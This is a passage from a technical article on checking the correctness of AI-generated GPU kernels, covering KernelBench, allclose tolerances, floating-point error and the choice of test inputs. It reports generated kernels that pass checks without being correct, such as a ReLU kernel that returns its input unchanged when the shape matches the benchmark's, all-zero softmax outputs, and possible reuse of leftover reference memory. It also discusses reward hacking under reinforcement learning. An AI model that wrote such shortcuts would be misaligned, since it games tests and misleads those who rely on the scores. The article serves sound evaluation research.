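# Verifying the correctness of AI-generated numerical kernels

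## What a kernel computes and how it is usually tested

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and computes one operation, such as the product of two matrices, or a few operations fused into one. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in training and running neural networks, and fast ones are hard to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the attention step of Transformer models. It appeared five years after the Transformer, and a version adapted to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs came two years after those GPUs were released.

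Language models now write kernels too, and each new kernel has to be checked for correctness. The usual method is differential testing, which runs the new kernel and a trusted, slower implementation, called the reference, on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The checker consists of the test inputs, the comparison and the permitted difference between outputs. The harness is the program that loads a kernel, runs the checker and times the kernel. According to Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Checker*, the results are now used to rank models publicly, to choose kernels for production experiments, and as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. A model that trains against a weak checker learns to write kernels that pass it, whether or not they are correct.

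### Threads, blocks and the common operations

A kernel's code describes the work of one thread, a single sequence of instructions, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once on different pieces of the data. On NVIDIA GPUs, 32 threads that execute together form a warp. Several warps form a block, and a common block size is 256 threads, or eight warps. Threads in a block can exchange data through shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. A barrier is an instruction at which every thread in the block waits for the others to reach it. If the programmer leaves out a barrier, a thread may read a value from shared memory before another thread has written it. Blocks run in no fixed order, and an ordinary barrier does not synchronize threads in different blocks.

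The benchmark's launch post, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, contains a short kernel that adds two vectors, which a language model wrote in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. Each thread multiplies its block's number by 256, adds its own number within the block, and so gets a position in the vector. It then adds the two elements at that position. A vector of 1,000 elements needs four blocks, which makes 1,024 threads, so 24 threads have nothing to do. A one-line test, the bounds guard, stops them from writing past the end of the vector. For a vector of exactly 1,024 elements the guard makes no difference, and a kernel without it gives the right answer. Lengths like 1,000 or 1,025, which leave a block partly filled, are boundary shapes. ("Shape" means the dimensions of a tensor, and a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.)

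A handful of operations come up again and again in work on generated kernels:

- Matrix multiplication computes each entry of the output as a sum of products, C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj.
- Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, by computing exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j). Careful implementations subtract the row's largest value first, because exp of a large number overflows.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero: max(x, 0).
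- GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
- Normalisation subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero.

ReLU and GELU process each element separately. The other three contain a reduction, a step that combines many numbers into one. A kernel keeps the running total of a reduction in a variable called an accumulator. Threads have to cooperate during a reduction, and rounding errors build up as it runs.

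### Number formats and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a significand that holds its digits. The table lists five formats. NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* gives the bit counts for TF32, fp16 and bf16, and ttsugriy's *Reduced Precision Training* gives the size of the fp32 significand. The last column shows the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold.

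| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Gap above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 11 | 52 | 0.0000000000000002 |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

TF32 differs from the other formats because it is a way of computing with numbers, not of storing them. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have CUDA cores, which work on one element at a time, and Tensor Cores, which multiply small tiles of matrices much faster. In TF32 mode, the matrices are stored in memory as fp32, but the Tensor Cores use only ten bits of each significand when they multiply. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at up to eight times the throughput on multiplications limited by computation. PyTorch, the machine-learning library in which most references are written, leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication and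 on for convolutions, according to its documentation. A reference that looks like fp32 code may therefore run its convolutions at lower precision. The accumulator's precision is chosen separately, and matrix multiplications on fp16 data usually keep their running totals in fp32.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, fp32 can give two different results for the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1. The first number is 2^24, and between 2^24 and 2^25 fp32 can represent only even integers. Adding from the left, the hardware rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216, and the second 1 is lost the same way. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 16,777,216 + 2 is exactly 16,777,218. The two results differ by about one part in eight million, but if the next step subtracts 16,777,216, one program ends with 0 and the other with 2, even though both followed the rules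 of fp32 arithmetic.

A kernel that sums a long row splits it among threads, adds up the pieces and then combines the partial sums, so changing the block size changes the order of the additions. Some kernels let blocks add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so they can return slightly different numbers on two runs with identical input. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) counts 126 measurably nondeterministic kernels in a set of 2,638. Requiring exact equality with the reference would fail many correct kernels. *CUDA-L2* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to produce fast matrix multiplications, gives the same reason for not requiring identical outputs in general, even though it compares against a plain fp32 computation on the CPU.

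### The allclose rule

Checkers therefore accept a small difference, the tolerance. Nearly all of them use the rule behind PyTorch's function allclose, which passes an element x of the kernel's output against the matching element y of the reference if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. The relative term grows with the size of the answer, as rounding errors tend to. The absolute term keeps the bound from approaching zero when y is near zero. Every element has to pass, so one bad value among millions fails the whole tensor.

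Suppose the reference gives y = 0.5, and atol and rtol are both 0.01. The permitted difference is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015, so a kernel that returns 0.512 passes and one that returns 0.517 fails. If y is 200, the permitted difference is 2.01, about one percent of y. If y is 0.001, the permitted difference is 0.01001, about ten times y, so a kernel can return zero, or even a number with the wrong sign, and pass.

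The rule's reliability depends on its two constants. *MKEvolve* (2026), which presents a system that uses several language-model agents to generate kernels, argues that the right tolerance depends on the data type, the operator, the size of the operands and the distribution of the inputs. But *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that published benchmarks commonly test each kernel on a small number of random inputs, with a fixed shape, data type and tolerance.

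### KernelBench

KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released with their February 2025 paper, set this pattern for generated kernels. It has 250 core tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a matrix multiplication followed by a bias and a ReLU, which a good kernel can fuse. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, including AlexNet and MiniGPT. A fourth level has 20 tasks built on models from the Hugging Face library, but the paper gives no baseline results for it and most later work leaves it out.

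Each task is a short PyTorch file. A class named Model holds the reference computation, and a function named get_inputs generates the input tensors. The language model reads the file and writes a replacement class, ModelNew, in which it may swap any of the PyTorch operations for kernels of its own. The harness then goes through these steps:

1. It compiles the new code. Code that does not compile or crashes when it runs fails the task.
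2. It draws random inputs of the shape the task prescribes, runs Model and ModelNew on them, and compares the outputs with allclose.
3. It repeats the comparison until it has done five draws. The shape stays the same and only the values change. All five must pass.
4. It runs the new code three times as a warm-up, times it 100 times and takes the mean. It times Model the same way, and the speedup is the reference's time divided by the new code's time.

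The score is called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and its speedup exceeds p:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[task i is correct and speedup_i > p]

If a model passes the check on 60 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those 60 kernels beat PyTorch, then fast_0, the rate of correct answers, is 60% and fast_1 is 25%. Errors in the checker distort both scores, probably fast_1 more, because a kernel that skips part of the work tends to be fast.

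Scores in the original paper were low. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two strongest models tested, had a fast_1 of 12%, 36% and 2% on the three levels from a single attempt. Fifteen months later, in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran tests with a stricter checker, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced at least one passing kernel in five attempts on 99% of level 1 and 96% of level 3. When nearly everything passes, we can learn little about the models from the pass rate, and the quality of the checker matters more than it did when most kernels failed to run.

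**The number of trials.** Ouyang and colleagues defend random testing partly on the ground that no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, since that would solve the halting problem. (A kernel at one fixed shape has a finite set of inputs, but there are too many to test: even two vectors of 128 fp32 numbers have 2^8192 possible values.) They add that kernels have simple control flow, so an error should show up on almost any input. To support their choice of five trials, they tested 100 generated kernels with both five and 100 trials. No kernel passed some trials and failed others. Fifty passed every trial in both runs, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the other 31 had the wrong output shape, crashed or did not compile.

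This is good evidence that a sixth draw from the same distribution adds nothing, but it is not evidence about inputs that the distribution never produces. A kernel that fails only on negative numbers would pass 100 trials out of 100 if every input were positive. Du and colleagues make this point to argue against fixing the benchmark with more random seeds.

The sources disagree about which distribution the benchmark's inputs are drawn from. The example task in the 2025 paper uses the standard normal distribution, and later notes by the same team describe that as the default. The 2026 audits by Zhang and colleagues and by Du and colleagues describe the standard inputs as uniform between 0 and 1. The range from 0 to 1 is the one to assume for the benchmark as it was audited in 2026.

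The test is much weaker when inputs are between 0 and 1 than when they are drawn from a normal distribution. The paper's example multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, so each output is a sum of 131,072 products. With normal inputs, the outputs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 362, and a relative tolerance of 0.01 allows an output of that size to be off by 3.6. With inputs between 0 and 1, every output is close to 32,768, with a standard deviation of only about 80, and the same tolerance allows an error of about 328. This is four times the standard deviation, so a kernel that returned 32,768 everywhere would be within tolerance for almost every entry.

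Testing at a single shape was deliberate. Stanford's launch post explains that the project wanted cheap, specialised kernels, and that code written for one shape can be much faster than general code.

Accounts of the original tolerance also differ, but the same Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab post confirms that atol and rtol were both 0.01. The lab calls this threshold generous and says it is meant to leave room for changes of precision and alternative algorithms. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also reports the absolute tolerance of 0.01 in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) and lists it among the benchmark's limitations. Later versions of the code set the tolerance by data type, at 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* tests its kernels against both settings, while Du and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still treat 0.01 as the official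 value, so figures from different audits do not always refer to the same test.

For comparison, PyTorch's own testing function defaults to a relative tolerance of 0.0000013 and an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 for fp32, according to the blogger drisspg (2025). For a reference value of 0.5, that permits a difference of about 0.00001. The original KernelBench permitted 0.015, about 1,400 times as much. PyTorch's defaults would be too strict for long reductions, where correct kernels differ by more than they allow, but KernelBench's tolerance was still very loose.

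### What version 0.1 changed

Several groups found problems in the tasks soon after release. METR removed 45 of the 250 before running its own tests. In some of the removed tasks, all outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where floating-point error can be large relative to the answer. In others, the outputs hardly changed from one random seed to the next, so a program could store an old answer and return it. Some tasks had a constant answer, such as the mean of a softmax, which is one divided by the length of the row whatever the input.

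Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision made in response. The largest change was to timing. Dozens of tasks had finished in microseconds on an H100 GPU, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel dominated the measurement. The revision resized the tensors in levels 1 and 2 to bring running times to between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The revision also repaired or replaced faulty tasks, but kept some that METR had flagged, because similar operations occur in real networks. Recurrent networks, which had carried a hidden state from one call to the next, now take that state as an input and return it.

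Two additions concern correctness. The first, a function called rand_mix, draws inputs from a pool of distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but the tasks use it only if the user swaps it in. The second checks whether a measured time is possible on the hardware. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in bf16, so a kernel that performs them all needs at least about 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time means that the kernel skipped work or that the timer is wrong.

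The basic procedure stayed the same. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, an implementation of version 0.1 in a UK government collection of benchmarks, still runs five trials by default and requires all five to pass. The larger tensors may have weakened the comparison for some operations. The outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so they are smaller on average in a longer row, which puts them further below an absolute tolerance of 0.01.

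### Four ways a passing kernel can be wrong

A pass on KernelBench means the kernel's outputs agreed with the reference outputs, within the tolerance, on five random inputs of one shape. When Du and colleagues planted small faults in correct kernels, 16.9% of the detectable faults were not caught. It helps to distinguish four kinds of incorrect kernel that pass, because a measure that stops one kind may not stop another.

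The most ordinary case is an accidental bug. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a generated kernel that should compute the mean of exp(x) over a tensor. The kernel is written in Triton, a Python-like language in which the programmer masks out positions past the end of the data. The code fills the masked positions with zero, as is usual for a sum, and then takes the exponential. Since exp(0) is 1, each masked position adds 1 to the total. The paper's benchmark caught the error, but a weaker one might not have. With 1,000 elements in blocks of 256, there are 24 masked positions, so the mean is too high by 0.024. For normally distributed inputs, the true mean is about 1.65, and the original KernelBench rule permits a difference of 0.026. With 1,024 elements, no positions are masked and the error disappears.

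The same code seems to contain another bug. Block 0 sets the total to zero and every block then adds its share, but nothing makes the other blocks wait for block 0, so it can erase shares already added. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the padding alone. A timing bug like this may show up in only one run in a thousand.

Researchers disagree over whether a kernel that fails only at untested shapes has a bug. *The Correctness Illusion* counts such kernels as wrong. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed in their stricter test because they consider building a kernel for one shape a legitimate optimisation. Each position makes sense for different uses. It is reasonable to specialise a kernel if it rejects other shapes with an error message, but a kernel that accepts them and returns wrong numbers is a hazard to anyone who puts it in a library.

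An undeclared loss of precision is harder to judge. In an fp32 task, a kernel can gain speed by rounding its data to fp16 or bf16, or by switching on TF32. The old tolerance could hardly detect this, because rounding to bf16 causes an error of at most 0.004 near 1, and the rule with both constants at 0.01 permits 0.02. The later fp32 setting permits 0.0002 near 1, which is less than the worst rounding error of fp16. KernelBench was openly intended to allow changes of precision, so a kernel that uses fp16 and says so in its documentation has broken no rule of the original benchmark. It becomes a problem when users take it for an fp32 kernel, or when someone compares its speed with that of a reference that computed in full precision.

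A shortcut fitted to the test inputs gives exactly the right answer on everything the checker tries. Zhang and colleagues found a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returns its input unchanged if the input's shape matches the benchmark's. The benchmark's inputs lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU also leaves numbers unchanged, so no tolerance, however tight, would expose the shortcut, but a single negative number would. Such shortcuts are easy to confuse with valid algebraic simplifications. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) names two functions that uniform random inputs cannot test properly, mean(softmax(x)) and relu(x − 2). A kernel that returns the constant for the mean of a softmax is correct for every finite input, so the flaw is in the task, which requires only a constant. A kernel that returns zeros for relu(x − 2) passes when all the inputs are below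 2, but is wrong for every number above 2.

A kernel can pass by exploiting the test harness without doing the task. METR discarded one implausibly fast result. Its researchers believe the code allocated uninitialized memory for its output and received the block where the reference had just left the correct answer. The code may have been a mistake that happened to score well. The kernel would still pass with new inputs, odd shapes or a tighter tolerance, because the reference computes a fresh answer each time and leaves it in the same place. Running the generated kernel before the reference would expose the problem.

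## Choosing the error tolerance

A tolerance that is too loose lets incorrect kernels pass (false acceptance), and one that is too tight fails correct kernels (false rejection). Both happen even with kernels that people write and maintain by hand. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a library for running language models, where a kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted its output for some sequences. The test set both the absolute tolerance (atol) and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.5, so a kernel could return 0 where the right answer was 1 and still pass. The test was also weak because it compared only a small part of the output. The fix lowered both tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

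Shi also tested correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, with PyTorch's default tolerances, and 24% of the runs failed. The reference was often less accurate than the kernel. In one failed run, the kernel returned 0.00146484, close to the fp64 result of about 0.00146491, while the PyTorch reference, running in bf16, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high.

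An fp64 reference avoids this problem, but some tasks remain unreliable even with one. Du and colleagues found two networks in KernelBench's level 3 where the official fp32 reference differs from its fp64 version by more than the benchmark's tolerance, in one case by as much as 0.74. Scores on these two tasks mean very little, whichever reference the checker uses.

The choice of tolerance also changes benchmark scores. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their fp32 tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 for the same kernels, the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup on the solved tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the solved set lost tasks with long reductions, where the model's kernels tended to be slow.

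Zhang and colleagues regard the lost kernels as correct because they estimate that rounding error in a sum of a million terms can reach 0.00012, and several times that after further steps. That estimate is twice what it should be, because they used 0.00000012 for 2^-24, which is about 0.00000006. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83% of the tasks at both tolerances, so kernels can meet the tighter one on most tasks. Some of GPT-5.5's lost kernels may therefore have been inaccurate.

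Tolerances tend to get looser over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened a tolerance about 2.5 times as often as they tightened one. One would expect this, because a false rejection stops somebody's work and a false acceptance goes unnoticed. One test in Liger-Kernel now has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

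One KernelBench task applies softmax to the rows of a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix. Each output row sums to 1, so the average element is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so exp(x) lies between 1 and 2.72, with an average of 1.72. The largest output is therefore about 2.72 / (393,216 × 1.72), or 0.0000040.

Suppose a kernel writes nothing but zeros. For the largest element, the allclose rule with both constants at 0.01 requires

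|0 − 0.0000040| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · 0.0000040

The left side is about 2,500 times smaller than the right side, and for every other element it is smaller still. The zeros pass every trial, as Du and colleagues point out. With both constants at 0.0001, KernelBench's later setting for fp32, there is still room to spare by a factor of 25. Even PyTorch's much stricter default for fp32 lets the zeros through, because its absolute part is 0.00001. (This makes it hard to see why Zhang and colleagues list softmax among the operations that fail at 0.0001.)

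Dividing the allclose bound by |y| gives the largest relative error that can pass:

rtol + atol / |y|

The second term grows as the output shrinks. For a softmax over 64 elements, Du and colleagues put the largest undetectable relative error at 0.39. Over 393,216 elements it is about 2,500, so a kernel can return about 2,500 times the right answer and still pass. Returning zero gives a relative error of 1, so with inputs between 0 and 1, zeros begin to pass once the row is longer than about 160 elements.

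In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) looked for the same weakness in the first 60 tasks of level 1 and found it in four. The two norm tasks divide a tensor, or each row of it, by the square root of its sum of squares, which also makes the outputs small when the tensor is large.

| Task | Largest output | Do zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32)? | Do zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16)? |
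|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Two generated kernels passed the softmax task this way before the researchers noticed. The first applied softmax separately to each chunk of 1,024 elements, so each row added up to 384, the number of chunks in a row, instead of 1. Its outputs were around 0.001, 384 times too large, but the error was still well within the tolerance of 0.01. The kernel had a speedup of 1.74, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result.

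The second kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output. Its rows added up to 0.0026, which is 1,024 divided by 393,216, so it probably processed one chunk of each row and stopped. The researchers investigated only because its 283x speedup would have required moving data faster than the GPU's memory could.

Both kernels look like the result of ordinary mistakes in dividing a row into chunks. Agarwal and colleagues call them exploits, but nobody was training the model on the benchmark's scores. Reinforcement learning on those scores would have given the second kernel a very large reward.

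Sometimes the easiest fix is to change the task so that its outputs are much larger than the tolerance. The same team built a benchmark for recommender systems and found that the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they changed the initial values of the data, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. Taking the logarithm of a softmax also makes the outputs larger in magnitude, at around −13 for a row of 393,216 elements. Du and colleagues found that the tolerance hid 28 planted faults in softmax kernels and nine in log-softmax kernels with the same structure.

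### Errors that depend on the input

The rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, but the result can be small if positive and negative terms cancel. A correct kernel can then have a very large relative error. When Du and colleagues multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300 in a reduction over 4,096 terms, a correct kernel failed at the official tolerance. Much larger inputs of a single sign did not cause this failure, because the output grew too and the relative part of the tolerance grew with it.

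Division can have the same effect. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides each row by the square root of its mean square, which magnifies every rounding error when the row's values are near zero. Shi simulated correct bf16 kernels for the gradient of RMSNorm, with atol and rtol set to the same value. The kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 to pass on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on rows close to zero. A checker that uses 0.125 everywhere is therefore 20 times looser than necessary on normally distributed inputs. *MKEvolve* reports the same pattern for a matrix multiplication, whose error varied by many orders of magnitude with the scale of the inputs.

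### Measuring the error of a correct kernel

One way to choose a tolerance is to run a kernel known to be correct and see how large its errors are. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, does this separately for each operation and data type. Each run yields one number, the largest absolute difference from an fp64 reference. The tolerance is

atol = 1.5 · (95th percentile of those numbers)

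The percentile keeps a single unusual run from setting the limit, and the factor 1.5 leaves some margin. The resulting tolerances were far below the hand-picked ones. For attention in fp16, the limit fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. For layer normalisation in fp32, it fell only from 0.0001 to 0.000014.

Sarkar then applied the new limits to stored results from seven kernels with deliberate bugs. Detection rose from 1,805 to 2,034 of 2,467 runs (73.2% to 82.4%). False rejections rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels (1.1%). Most of the gain came from softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. Detection of one such bug in fp16 rose from 28% to 66% of runs, while detection of a GELU bug stayed at 96% because its errors were large enough to exceed the old tolerance.

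The 1.1% figure is probably too low for new kernels, because Sarkar set the tolerances using the same correct kernels that the figure counts and did not hold back any runs for a separate test. All the runs used one type of GPU. The method also sets only an absolute tolerance, which does not grow with the magnitude of the output.

*MKEvolve* sets its error limits by taking the largest error over 20 correct runs and adding three standard deviations. It applies these limits to every intermediate result as well as the final output, so a later step is less likely to mask an error.

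### Deriving the tolerance from rounding error

If no trusted kernel exists for an operation, a tolerance can come from the theory of rounding error instead. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses this rule for reductions:

atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the accumulator's format, N is the number of terms, and scale is the typical size of the output. For 4,096 terms in fp32, √N is 64 and ε is 0.00000012, so the tolerance is about 0.000031 times the scale.

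The square root comes from treating the rounding errors as random. Each addition can round up or down, so most of the errors cancel and their total grows in proportion to √N. In the worst case, they all go in the same direction and the total grows in proportion to N. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) uses the worst-case form for sums, N · ε · max|x|, where max|x| is the largest input. For 4,096 terms, the factor N · ε is 0.00049, which is 16 times the factor in the square-root rule. For 393,216 terms, it is 0.047, which is 157 times the square-root factor.

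In low precision, the worst-case error bound becomes useless after relatively few additions. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (Hallman, 2021) gives the largest relative error of a single bf16 rounding as about 0.004, so the bound reaches 100% after 256 additions. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) found that bounds based on random errors are typically about 100 times tighter than worst-case bounds.

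How safe is the factor of 4? Shi quotes a theorem by Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary for a sum of n products. The error stays below

λ · √n · u · Σ|x_i · y_i|

with a probability of at least about 1 − 2n · exp(−λ²/2), where u is half of ε. The factor of 4 therefore corresponds to λ = 8. For 4,096 terms, the chance of a correct sum exceeding the limit is then about one in ten billion, provided that "scale" means the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If it means the size of the output, cancellation can still cause a false rejection. The theorem also assumes that the errors behave as if they were random. As Shi notes, this fails for a tensor of identical values, where the same error can repeat at every step.

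Because the rule multiplies by the scale, it rejects an output of all zeros in the softmax example. The factor for 393,216 terms is 0.0003 and the outputs are at most 0.0000040, so the tolerance is about 0.000000001, and the error from returning zeros is more than 3,000 times that. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, ε · √N · max|y|, but only to raise the absolute tolerance when the fixed value is too small. This prevents false rejections but doesn't lower the tolerance for small outputs.

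A derived tolerance is usually looser than a measured one. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that a correct kernel deviated from the reference by 0.00000029, about 110 times less than the limit of 0.000031, while wrong kernels deviated by at least 0.0024. The limit separates the two, but a fault that makes a kernel 50 times less accurate would still pass. More detailed error models give tighter limits. *V-ABFT* (2026), a method for detecting hardware faults during matrix multiplication, uses the variance of the data to set limits that are 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in fp32 and 48 to 158 times in bf16.

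Shi derives a separate error limit for every output element. The tester writes the reference as a short program and notes the number format to which each step rounds its result. The tool runs this program in fp64 on the actual test inputs and tracks an error bound for each value. It gave no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one of the GPUs, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerance rules caught between 59 and 83. This is the best evidence so far for making the tolerance depend on the input, but someone has to write the annotated program for every operation and keep it consistent with the rounding the kernel is allowed to do.

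### Starting from what the application can bear

Neither method answers the question of how accurate the result needs to be. Veit wants every kernel to have a written specification, with a tolerance based on the number format, the operation's condition number and a stated error budget for the application. The condition number is the factor by which a computation magnifies a small relative error in its input. If the steps after the kernel have a condition number κ, and the application can accept a relative error B in the final result, the kernel's relative error should be at most

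B / κ

With a budget of 1% and a condition number of 20, that is 0.0005.

For a sum of products, the condition number κ is Σ|a_i · x_i| / |Σ a_i · x_i|. It equals 1 if all the products have the same sign. For the products 1,000 and −999, it is 1,999. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) show that κ varies widely between the outputs of a single layer. They computed each layer in low precision, estimated the condition numbers and recomputed only the sensitive outputs in higher precision. On small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, this was often much more accurate than low precision alone, while using far fewer computing resources than high precision throughout.

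Some outputs can tolerate far more error than others without harming the final answer. Setting a tolerance this way is harder for a large language model, because the error budget has to cover many kernels run in sequence. A public benchmark isn't tied to a particular application, so any budget chosen for it would be arbitrary. The approach suits a company that is about to deploy a kernel in a known model and can measure the effect on that model's accuracy.

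### The circularity objection

Veit argues that setting the tolerance to one implementation's measured error is circular. The test then shows only whether a kernel is more or less accurate than that implementation, which gives no independent reason to call either one correct.

Sarkar's method can partly answer this objection. It measures a kernel's error against an fp64 computation, adds a 50% margin, and uses the resulting tolerance to judge other kernels. The deliberate bugs separately test whether the tolerances catch faults, and the new tolerances caught 229 more faulty runs. But the objection still applies to a correct kernel that works differently from the calibrated one, for example by adding numbers in a legitimate but less accurate order. Calibrating on several independent implementations would reduce this risk. An unnoticed loss of precision in the calibration kernel is a worse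 problem, because the tolerance then allows the same error in every other kernel.

The alternatives also rely on measurement. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* calibrated its tolerance model on six hand-written kernels. Veit's worked example, an attention kernel in an 8-bit format, uses a relative tolerance of 0.005 that supposedly follows from the format's rounding error. That rounding error is 0.0625, more than 12 times the tolerance, and the paper does not show the derivation. The tolerance happens to be about twice the error of 0.0023 that Veit cites for an existing kernel.

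The square-root rule seems the best starting point for a benchmark with many operations, because it needs no trusted kernel and its tolerance scales with the size of the output. Where a correct kernel exists, measuring its error is a quick way to find out how much looser the rule is than it needs to be.

### Elements, digits and whole tensors

A checker also needs a measure of the difference between two tensors. The element-by-element allclose rule misses faults in small outputs. It also misses errors that are small in every element but mostly have the same sign, which can add up when a later step sums the tensor.

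Relative error, |x − y| / |y|, catches the all-zeros softmax. But when the correct answer is at or near zero, a harmless rounding error produces an enormous relative error. Agarwal and colleagues replaced tiny values of |y| with 10^-12 to avoid dividing by zero, and three correct convolutions then appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10^11. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for neural processing units, starts with relative error but makes an exception for very small values and results of cancellation. For these, it counts the absolute errors and compares the count with that from a CPU run in the same precision.

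The distance between two values in ULPs (units in the last place) is the number of steps from one to the other, where each step moves to the next number that the format can hold. One limit can therefore serve several formats. The measure reveals lost precision well. For example, an fp32 result that the kernel has rounded to fp16 can be off by 4,096 steps. Like relative error, it exaggerates small differences close to zero. There are almost 900 million fp32 numbers between 0 and 0.000001, so a correct kernel that returns 0.000001 instead of 0 appears to have a huge error. Veit recommends ULPs for fp32 kernels in which rounding is the main source of error.

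A norm reduces the whole tensor to one number. The relative L2 error is the square root of the summed squared differences, divided by the square root of the reference's summed squared values. It is 1 for a kernel that returns zeros and about 383 for the kernel that applied softmax in chunks. Cosine similarity, which some kernel libraries use in their tests, would not have revealed the error in the chunked kernel, because it ignores overall scale and the outputs were nearly proportional to the correct ones.

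The L2 error can hide a few bad elements among many good ones because, as El arar and colleagues write, norms smudge the errors of different components together. Suppose a row has 4,097 outputs of equal size and a kernel leaves the last one at zero, a typical mistake at a boundary shape. The relative L2 error is √(1/4,097), or 0.016, which is within the limit of 0.02 that Agarwal and colleagues use. They therefore also require the largest single error divided by the largest output to be below 0.05. This second limit catches the missing element, but it can still miss a zeroed output if the correct value is less than a twentieth the size of the largest output. Budanaz and colleagues combine an L2 limit with the allclose rule, so that each catches some errors the other misses.

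Some faults hardly change the output. One KernelBench task computes a hinge loss, averaged over about a billion combinations of predictions and targets. Zhang and colleagues found a kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 that matched the targets to the rows of the predictions instead of the columns. With random predictions and targets, the correct and incorrect averages are both close to 1 and typically differ by about 0.00001. The kernel passed at a tolerance of 0.001 and would probably have passed at 0.0001 too. The square-root rule permits an error of 0.016 for a sum of that length. The averages would have differed clearly if the predictions in each column had tended towards that column's target, as they do in a trained classifier.

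## Choosing the test inputs

A tolerance check can only catch errors that the test inputs trigger. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song et al., 2026) re-tested 838 published CUDA kernels and found that increasing the number of random draws from five to 32 raised the number of failing kernels only from 177 to 179. Inputs of the same shapes that included zeros, extreme magnitudes and unusual values at the edges of the tensor made 309 kernels fail. Some of the extra failures are debatable. For example, one kernel adds 10^-12 before dividing by a norm, a common guard against division by zero, so when the inputs are tiny, its infinite outputs are not in the same places as the reference's.

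### How a kernel fuzzer works

Fuzzing means generating many varied test inputs automatically, usually from a recorded random seed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a fuzzer that Sarkar built for kernels. It works in these steps:

1. It reads a schema, which names the operation's dimensions and ties the inputs together. For a matrix multiplication, A has the shape M × K and B has the shape K × N. If the fuzzer chose the shape of each matrix separately, the two would rarely fit together.
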